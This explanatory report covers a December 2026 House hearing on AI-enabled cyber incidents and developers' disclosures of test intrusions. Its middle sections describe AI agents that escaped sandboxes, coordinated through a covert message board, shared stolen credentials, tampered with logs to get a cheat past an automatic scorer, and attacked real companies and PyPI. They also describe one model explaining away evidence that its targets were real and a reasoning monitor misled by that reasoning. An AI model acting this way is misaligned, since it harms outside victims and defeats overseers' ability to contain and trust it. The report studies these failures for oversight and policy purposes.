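# "Defend, Detect, Disclose": the House Oversight hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents, December 2, 2026

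## The hearing, its members and its witnesses

On December 2, 2026, two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives held a joint hearing titled "Defend, Detect, Disclose: Responding to AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents". An AI-enabled cyber incident is a breach or disruption of computer systems in which an AI system did, or helped with, a material part of the work. In the title, "defend" means keeping intruders out, "detect" means noticing those who get in, and "disclose" means telling whoever needs to know, who may be a customer, a government agency or the next likely target.

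A run of break-ins over the previous six months prompted the hearing. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) attributes them to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. In many of the reported cases, no person had asked the model to hack anything.

*Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), the House Oversight Committee's official notice, lists the hearing for 1:00 pm in room 2154 of the Rayburn House Office Building. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chairs one of the two panels, the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, chairs the other, the Subcommittee on Economic Growth, Energy Policy, and Regulatory Affairs. When this Congress began in 2025, Democrats made Shontel Brown of Ohio the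 ranking member, or minority lead, on Mace's panel and Maxwell Frost of Florida the ranking member on Burlison's. The notice was online by November 24, and the chairs announced the hearing on November 25 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, which is probably why some accounts date the hearing to November.

### What the title runs together

The phrase "AI-enabled cyber incidents" covers events that differ a good deal in who intended what.

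The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes two recent cases of attackers using AI in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The campaign succeeded against devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June another attacker ran several AI agents in a private laboratory. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using accounts, to complete a task. These agents looked for new attack techniques in published security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported the results. GAO took both cases from industry reporting, a sign of how much the government still relies on private firms to learn of such attacks.

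Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, told a House hearing in December 2025 about a Chinese-sponsored campaign that used the company's Claude model. He said the campaign suggested that agents could automate 80 to 90 percent or more of the human tasks in an effective attack, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. People still made the decision to attack, and they deceived the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing.

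In a test intrusion, nobody makes that choice. The model breaks into a real outside system while its own company is testing it. Developers normally run such tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the tested program away from real systems, so a test intrusion means the sandbox had a gap or was missing. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that House members had unveiled a bill after a hack by an OpenAI model. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

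AI can also cause trouble without breaking into anything, because each vulnerability it finds makes work for other people. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. GAO notes that defenders already use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code. Thompson (2026), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, pointed to announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI that their latest models could find and exploit such flaws, and saw both risks and opportunities for defenders. Once a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write a patch, which is a software change that repairs it. Every hospital, bank or water utility that runs the software then has to install the patch, ideally before an attacker with a similar model finds the same flaw. The discovery leads to an incident only if someone exploits the flaw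 or a hurried patch breaks a working system.

These differences matter because the laws under discussion suit some cases better than others. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes criminal liability depend on intent, so it fits a thief who directs an AI agent much better than a laboratory whose test went wrong. Requiring victims to report break-ins could cover both of those cases, but not a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

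### The four witnesses

One witness came from a cybersecurity company and three from policy nonprofits. None came from a frontier model developer or a federal agency, so members could not question the firms whose models had broken into other people's systems or the officials who would have to enforce a new rule.

Sam Rubin is a senior vice president at Palo Alto Networks, where he leads consulting and threat intelligence for Unit 42, which investigates breaches for clients and studies attackers. His company biography, *Sam Rubin*, lists more than 20 years in the field. He was previously an executive at The Crypsis Group, an incident response firm that Palo Alto Networks bought in 2020, and had testified to Congress before on ransomware and AI threats. Rubin told the members that organizations should let AI do more of the detecting and responding, according to White's *US House subcommittee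 weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. His employer sells firewalls and security software, including AI tools that watch a client's network, so it would benefit if organizations followed this advice. His account of how attacks unfold still deserves weight, since few people see as many breaches from the inside.

Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies and is generally wary of new restrictions on them. He was previously chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. According to his biography on the website of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization, he also has a law degree and two computer science degrees, and worked at the telecom law firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer. At the hearing he argued for using existing law,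 above all Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and which the FTC already enforces.

Morgan Plummer is vice president of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation. DefenseScoop's *Morgan Plummer* lists earlier posts as professor of practice at the US Air Force Academy and managing director of the Defense Department's National Security Innovation Network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Doug Calidas*, a profile of a colleague, describes the organization as a policy advocacy nonprofit that wants to protect the public from harm while fostering innovation. On December 2, Plummer asked Congress to impose duties on frontier developers, including giving access to independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test a developer's models or safeguards.

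Nick Leiserson is president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit whose projects include a task force on ransomware and a coalition to defend schools from cyberattack. He previously worked at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and, before that, in a congressional office. His written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), examines three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage. He also pressed for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) to take effect. Under the law, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency, must require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to report cyber incidents.

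Chilson and Plummer disagree less than their organizations' reputations suggest. Chilson allowed for a new, clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks if regulators conclude that current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe, while Plummer would not wait for that conclusion.

### What the members said

Burlison wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones", and named the laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers. He also doubted that Congress could keep up, arguing that if a rule takes two or three years to write, the technology will look entirely different by the time it arrives. That objection is strongest against rules that prescribe particular technical safeguards. A duty to report a break-in stays relevant much longer, and the CFAA itself dates from 1986. Burlison did support some new legislation. White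 reports that he called for better federal privacy protections, saying Americans fear AI companies will use their data in ways they never agreed to.

Mace suggested that private organizations may need to lead in strengthening safeguards. Frost said that a firm whose models can carry out such breaches must secure its own systems, and that it cannot use a model's strength or unpredictability as an excuse when the firm itself left a way in.

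Reporters described the hearing differently. White reported that members of Mace's subcommittee indicated that current legislation may be enough, while Johnson reported that Democrats promised investigations and new constraints on AI companies. Both accounts are fair to what they describe, because White leads with the Republican chairs and Johnson with the party about to replace them. The committee released its own summary on December 3 under Chairman James Comer's name, with the headline "Federal Government Must Adapt to Evolving AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents", according to Targeted News Service. That headline places the burden on the government, whereas Frost had placed it on the companies.

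### What a subcommittee hearing can do

A hearing's main purpose is to gather evidence. The Oversight Committee swears in its witnesses, so a knowingly false answer can lead to prosecution. The transcript and written statements go into a printed record, such as the one the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) produced for its hearing on AI and cybersecurity that December. Members can later use that record to draft bills, and lawyers can use it to argue about what Congress knew when it acted. Members can also use a hearing to press agencies, asking in public why a rule is late and following up with letters and document requests. If those fail, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

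A hearing cannot make law. A bill normally goes through the committee in charge of its subject, then must pass the full House and the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. House rules let the Oversight Committee investigate almost anything, but it has charge of few of the laws that came up on December 2. The Judiciary Committee handles the CFAA, Homeland Security handles CISA and its reporting rule, and Energy and Commerce handles the FTC. Oversight's legislative work covers how the federal government runs itself, including the security of agencies' computers, which may explain the emphasis of the December 3 headline. Even if every member had agreed on a new duty for AI developers, the two subcommittees would have had to leave the legislation to another committee.

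### The election and other House hearings

Democrats won the House in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Johnson writes that a backlash against AI across the political spectrum featured prominently in the campaign. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who will largely decide which witnesses to call and whether to use subpoenas. The companies missing from the December panel could find it harder to stay away from the next one. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January expire, and the new House will still need the Senate and President Trump to enact legislation. There is some Republican interest in AI legislation. In November, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, joined two Democrats to put forward an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

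The Oversight Committee's tone on AI had changed quickly. In September 2025, Mace opened a hearing on the future of AI by stressing the need to keep the technology growing so that the United States stays dominant, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifteen months later, she presided over the hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents.

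The House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA, had taken up the subject earlier. Graham appeared at the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) on December 17, 2025, alongside Royal Hansen of Google, a quantum security executive and an investor. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), members of both parties left the hearing alarmed and unsure what to do. On June 4, 2026, the committee's cybersecurity panel held a hearing on frontier models, AI agents and AI coding tools. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, lists witnesses from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), a security start-up and a digital rights group. The witnesses saw strong uses for AI in defense but cautioned that it had lowered the barriers to sophisticated attacks, according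 to the committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

The same panel meets again on December 10, 2026, for the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*, a hearing on frontier AI, risks to encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. Its four witnesses come from the security companies Dragos and Armadin, a coalition focused on industrial equipment security, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Again, no witness comes from a frontier developer.

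## Intrusions by AI models during company tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of how their models broke into other organizations' systems, and Meta and Google have confirmed cases of their own. There are seven cases in total, the earliest from January 2026. In each case, the developer was measuring how well its model could hack and had instructed it to attack something, and the model attacked a real system.

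### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, gave the first public account of the break-in. An AI agent system had spent a weekend moving through part of the company's production infrastructure, the computers that run the site. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, but the company did not know whose agent system it was. By the time of the post, Hugging Face had closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement.

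On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the break-in. Johnson's report on the hearing wrongly attributes it to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's technical report on the incident names two models, both its own: an unreleased research model that carried out most of the break-in, and a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an account of three other break-ins, also attributes this one to OpenAI's models. It came out nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may explain the mix-up.

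The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can find a vulnerability in a program and build a working attack on it. The set includes 198 exercises that no model has solved, and its creators have said that some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck searched for the answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might host them, reached the open internet on July 8, and were running their own code on the company's servers by July 11.

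OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes and did not intend them to work together. The agents found a way to leave notes for one another in software that all the sandboxes shared, and used this improvised message board to pass on stolen credentials and techniques that had worked. Of the exercises mentioned on the board, 93 percent were from the group that no model had solved.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the automatic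 scorer accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs. OpenAI also found such attempts, but says that none it saw altered the logs its monitors read. Redwood Research says the investigators took no payment. Their review mostly covered July 7 to 13 and left out the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI handled its own investigation.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. In under 13 hours, they expanded their access from one server to administrator-level control across several of the company's computing clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that the public models and datasets on its site had been tampered with. Such tampering could have done much wider damage, since other people download and build on them. Agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder.

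OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Late on July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the shared software. Responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the software offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

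On July 17, after learning of the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. A new alert came on July 19. When the two companies compared stolen credentials the next day, they found they were probably investigating the same intruder.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It found three cases in 141,006 test runs and disclosed them on July 30. Staff found a fourth in August, when they were assembling transcripts for METR and came across a batch that the first search had missed. Before disclosing that case on September 9, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

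All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an independent company that builds and helps run such tests, made the exercises. In each case, the model had internet access, despite a statement in its prompt that it did not.

Anthropic considered the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most serious in direct impact. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model also deleted records, according to the September assessment.

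Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database. In the third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding that the machine had no connection to the exercise.

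The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others. The two victims the company had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which the company counts separately. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The model had internet access by design in that test.

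### Meta and Google

Meta's case became public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported for The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. On August 5, Meta confirmed that a model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, but did not name the victim. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that no "sandbox escape" had occurred.

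Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular was running. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that it stopped each time after identifying the company as real (The Straits Times, 2026, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). It reportedly took no information from the companies' systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

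Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and made sure the three companies knew. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think it had to tell the public, and it confirmed the break-ins only on September 18, the day The Wall Street Journal reported them.

### From break-in to disclosure

| Case | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Developer told the public |
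|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September 9 |
| Meta | By late July | Late July | August 5 |
| Google | May | End of July | September 18 |

The developers went public fairly soon after they learned of the intrusions, except for Google, which waited seven weeks. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone knew about the intrusions. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have detected the intrusion itself. If it had not, some of the other cases might still be unknown. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic told Irregular its findings on July 27, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers by the end of the month.

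The seven incidents are therefore those that the developers found and made public. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) wrote to the White House about AI security. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that they cited revelations that OpenAI's staff may have failed for months to detect hundreds of such incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands".

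### How a closed test reached real systems

A sandbox for hacking tests must give the model a realistic computer, with tools to install and targets to attack, while preventing it from reaching anything else. These requirements are in tension, and the tests failed to meet them in two ways.

In Irregular's exercises, the internet connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically use the internet, so they had different ideas of how the tests would run. Anthropic concedes that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have exposed the problem sooner.

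Other choices made the open connection more dangerous. Irregular had given at least two of its fictional companies the names of real companies. Anthropic's prompts did not list the systems Claude was allowed to attack, and Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they shared an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages and could reach the internet. The agents found vulnerabilities in this service that its maker did not know about and used them to get out.

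The first kind of failure is much easier to prevent. A tester with a checklist would have caught Irregular's open connection in minutes. Nobody knew of the flaws in OpenAI's package service, so they could not have been on any checklist. A developer that wants to contain such a model therefore has to assume that one barrier will fail and put others behind it. OpenAI now also says that no single control deserves complete trust.

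### Human decisions and model behavior

Chilson told the subcommittees that human decisions lay behind the Hugging Face incident and similar ones. He said people built the sandboxes, handed out the credentials, chose the objectives and were in charge of the runs throughout.

The developers' own accounts support each of his points. Irregular left a connection open. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for its package service, and they used it to build their first message board. OpenAI also gave the agents exercises that may have had no solution, and its staff let a run continue after an alert. Many security professionals take a similar view. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, argues that companies can already monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behavior, though this sacrifices some capability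 and speed.

In July Anthropic explained its own cases in much the same way, as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and its developers' intentions). The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. In September the company reversed its position, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it wrote. It now judged the conduct misaligned, citing biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when that could cause harm.

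The best evidence for the change comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model at points in the middle of the original run and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system. The model could evidently recognize the signs, but explained them away during the task.

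The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead far less often. The internal research model had stopped its original attack, which gave Anthropic some optimism in July. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

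Chilson's explanation and Anthropic's are both true for most of these cases. TechSpot quotes Anthropic admitting to a "failure of operational security" and also to models that are not "perfectly aligned". The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But under the same fault by Irregular, Gemini stopped when it found that its targets were real, while Opus 4.7 kept going. Gemini's better conduct limited the damage, but it had already broken into three companies by the time it stopped.

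Chilson could extend his argument to training, since people also train the models. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind its research model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with systems outside their task. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent. These were human decisions too, but their effects were much harder to foresee than the effect of an open internet connection. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no definite one. When a developer has not identified the cause of a behavior, it can hardly take reasonable care beyond containing the result.

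The two explanations conflict over what needs fixing. If the sandbox was the whole problem, a developer can repair it and carry on as before. But if the model's conduct was part of the problem, it can recur wherever the model is allowed internet access, which includes much of its ordinary use. The sandbox explanation fits poorly with two of the incidents. In the UK AI Security Institute's, nobody had left a connection open by mistake. In Hugging Face's, the agents broke through controls that were in place, and OpenAI itself calls their behavior misaligned.

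Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its later tests are only partly reassuring. In a simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did such things about 30 percent of the time. Neither explanation settles who is liable. Criminal liability depends on intent, and civil liability depends largely on reasonable care.

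### Safeguards switched off for testing

OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately ran these tests without the classifiers that protect their public products. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. The companies wanted to know what the models could do when nothing blocked them. Johnson reports that Chilson and METR have both said lowered safeguards were part of the cause of the intrusions.

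The developers' own experiments suggest that the safeguards on public products reduce such attacks. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software setup of its public products. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the company's first three incidents. Both companies ran these checks afterwards, on attacks they already understood, so the results probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness somewhat. Anthropic's models also attacked real systems even though they had kept their safety training.

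Leaving the safeguards on would defeat the purpose of the test, because it would then measure the safeguards as well as the model. With them off, containing the model depends almost entirely on the sandbox. In August, Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator from Delaware, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about the company's containment and about how it authorizes reduced safeguards during tests. Her second concern will matter more if Congress adopts Plummer's proposal for compulsory testing before release, because companies would probably then run more tests of this kind.

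METR's president, Chris Painter, raised a different problem at a Senate hearing in September. AI agents work so fast, and in such numbers, that companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. Anthropic has since shown how this monitoring can fail. When it gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and the harm unreal. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

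Painter also described the limits on outside checks. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI controls who gets access to its unreleased models, and nondisclosure agreements restrict some of what the investigators can discuss. However, METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Frost's argument

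Frost's refusal to accept that a model is "simply too strong or unpredictable to control" is especially persuasive in these cases. A developer runs a hacking test because it already suspects that the model may be dangerous. The stronger it believes the model to be, the less excuse it has for a weak sandbox. According to Johnson, Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has made a related complaint about chief executives who present rogue AI as inevitable.

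Frost's argument is strongest against the developers that used Irregular. Their models used an open connection, and Claude and Gemini then relied on basic techniques, so the models' strength explains very little about the intrusions. The developers could answer that their contractor was responsible for the gap. Meta's statement leaned toward that answer, whereas Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. Anthropic's position is stronger, since the developer chooses the contractor and decides to run its model without the usual safeguards.

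OpenAI has a more serious defense, because its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. The defense is weaker because agents had already used the same package service to reach the internet in May and had taken control of it in June, so OpenAI had good reason to expect another attempt when it restarted its tests on July 7. It would be much stronger if a model had escaped only once, through an unknown flaw, and staff had been watching the sandbox closely enough to stop it the same day, but that didn't happen in any of the seven cases.

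## The three cyber incidents in Nick Leiserson's testimony

Nick Leiserson's written testimony highlights three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage. His institute says they illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity, but it did not name any of the four in its summary of the testimony. White did not name them either when reporting what Leiserson told the members. Starks (2026) reported in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that federal officials and lawmakers have linked November's major tech outages to hurried patching rather than to attacks, but the institute did not say whether the outage in Leiserson's testimony was one of them.

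The institute calls the three events "cyber incidents", without the word "AI-enabled", so some may not have involved AI. A break-in without AI could still support his argument, because it can expose a weakness that attackers with AI could exploit far more often.

It is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Stolen passwords work the same way whether a person or an AI agent enters them, so a victim may see no difference. Better evidence comes from AI companies, which can examine how an attacker used their models, or from tools that investigators recover. Anthropic could describe the Chinese-sponsored campaign in detail because the attackers used its product. In the June case that GAO described, investigators uncovered the attacker's private testing setup. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private machines leaves no record with an AI company.

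### Leiserson's case for government help

White reports that, according to Leiserson, breaches at private companies "might be reported in some soda straw way" instead of going to the government until CIRCIA's reporting rule takes effect. The phrase suggests a clear view of one small spot without what surrounds it. Leiserson also argued that many organizations cannot afford to respond to the threats they face, so the government "needs to stand in" and support them.

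The two arguments depend on each other, because an agency can't help the victim of a break-in or warn the next target if it never hears about the attack, and a warning does little for a small utility with nobody on staff who can act on it. In the written testimony, Leiserson also asks Congress to "shore up our institutions" and to rally the public before a "coming storm".

His institute already works on the resource problem through its Fragile Foundations Sprint, which deals with AI-driven disruption to operators that provide services people need to stay alive but are "cyber-poor", meaning they have little money or staff for security. This work gives Leiserson some knowledge of these operators, but it also gives his institute an interest in the government prioritizing them.

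The February case in GAO's report is good evidence for his second argument, because the attacker had little skill and relied on commercial AI services. GAO found more broadly that AI increases the reach, speed and precision of traditional attacks. When each additional attempt takes very little money or effort, an attacker has less reason to skip a small town or a school district. Obscurity used to give these places some protection, and they have few other defenses.

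The same case suggests that some of the help could be cheap, since strong passwords and two-factor authentication would have closed the gaps the attacker used. These measures would have done much less against the agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes through unknown flaws. A small organization facing that kind of attacker would need someone to watch its systems and help it recover, which costs far more.

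States could pay, utilities could charge their customers more, or private organizations could take the lead, as Mace suggested, so a shortage of money doesn't by itself justify federal help. The case for federal help is strongest when the attacker works for a foreign government, which no town can deter, or when the damage spreads well beyond the victim. It is much weaker for a profitable company that chose to spend too little on security, because public help would reward the neglect. White does not report which cases Leiserson thinks warrant federal help.

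The government would also need the staff and money to do it. In January, Leiserson said the most significant shift under President Trump had been "on the implementation and budgetary side" and expressed concern about cuts, according to Medill on the Hill's *Congress aims for more active cybersecurity policy* (2026). The White House has said that individual departments and agencies are better placed to make technical security decisions and weigh them against their budgets. CISA, the agency most likely to help, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Congress will first have to restore some of that staff if it wants CISA to do this work for thousands of utilities, schools and hospitals.

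### The breach at the Treasury

On December 1, the day before Leiserson testified, members of the House Financial Services Committee discussed a breach at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspected money laundering. Neither the institute nor White published anything that identifies this breach as one of Leiserson's three incidents.

FinCEN announced the breach on the evening of Tuesday, November 24, in a banner on the website where banks file their reports. It said someone had gained unauthorized access to "a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some systems offline as a precaution. The filing site stayed up, though some services could be unavailable. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and CISA joined the investigation and that no hackers had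 claimed responsibility.

The bureau's records are unusually sensitive. Banks must file a suspicious activity report when they think a customer may be laundering money or committing certain other crimes, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. Someone who stole these reports could warn criminals that they were under suspicion, or blackmail people who have never been charged. FinCEN also holds a database of beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company.

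Investigators told FinCEN's filers and the public fairly little at first. A spokesperson told Greig there was no evidence of a breach of the beneficial ownership database or the database that holds the banks' reports. Two days after the announcement, FinCEN had still not said what the intruder had exposed, according to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026). FinCEN had given affected filers until December 30 to submit their reports, and it asked banks to call a hotline if they needed to send law enforcement a suspicious activity report in the meantime.

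Early assurances of this kind can change. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, disclosed a breach of a limited number of its email accounts. That April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident and that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. FinCEN's finding of "no evidence" came within about a day of its announcement, so it is reassuring but far from final.

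Greig also notes that several Chinese state-backed groups were accused of breaching the Treasury in 2024 and 2025. Those accusations are not evidence of who broke into FinCEN, though they make China a natural suspect.

At the December 1 hearing, Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, asked four financial regulators how they were protecting their own systems. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports their answers, most of which were general assurances. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said it was working closely with banks to understand how the banks use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities. John Crews of the National Credit Union Administration said its security audits had gone well and its 2027 budget proposal included substantial new spending on cybersecurity. Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said his agency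 was very focused on evolving threats.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, gave the most specific answer. He said the OCC had hired a new chief information security officer and a technology chief from the banking industry, and was closely examining its public websites. He also said the OCC, as part of the Treasury, draws on the department's cybersecurity resources. Sharing them makes sense for a bureau that could not afford the same protection alone, but another Treasury bureau had just suffered a breach.

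Maxine Waters of California, the committee's senior Democrat, partly blamed a rollback of guardrails and said the agency that catches financial criminals had become the victim of one. Bracken reports no evidence that the rollback let the intruder in or that the intruder used AI, although his article discusses the breach alongside a rise in AI-powered attacks.

The FinCEN breach supports only part of Leiserson's argument. FinCEN did not lack help, since the FBI and CISA were both involved by the day after the announcement. CIRCIA's rule would have changed little, because it targets critical infrastructure and a separate law already requires federal agencies to report incidents to CISA. The breach better supports Leiserson's call to shore up institutions. Bracken notes that the CIA and the FBI also suffered recent breaches. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by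 cyber incident* (2026) adds that the White House was reorganizing its cyber policy and operations after a change of leadership. The federal government can still help water utilities under these conditions, but it also has urgent problems of its own to fix.

### Attacks on industrial sites

Attackers also struck important industrial sites in the months before the hearing. On October 6, *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) reported that these attacks, along with "unforced errors" at leading AI companies, were raising alarm. Cybersecurity Dive tagged the article with energy, water, Iran, ransomware and hacktivists (people who break into systems for a political cause). These tags suggest a mix of targets and attackers, but they do not show who attacked which site or whether any attacker used AI. As with the FinCEN breach, there is no public sign that Leiserson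 used these attacks as examples.

A cyberattack on an industrial site can do physical harm. Water plants, power stations and factories use industrial control systems, which are computers that open valves, run pumps and set chemical doses. An intruder who gets into one of these systems can stop a process or make it unsafe, whereas an intruder in an office network usually steals or locks up data. Many of these systems are old, and their operators can't easily switch them off to install a patch.

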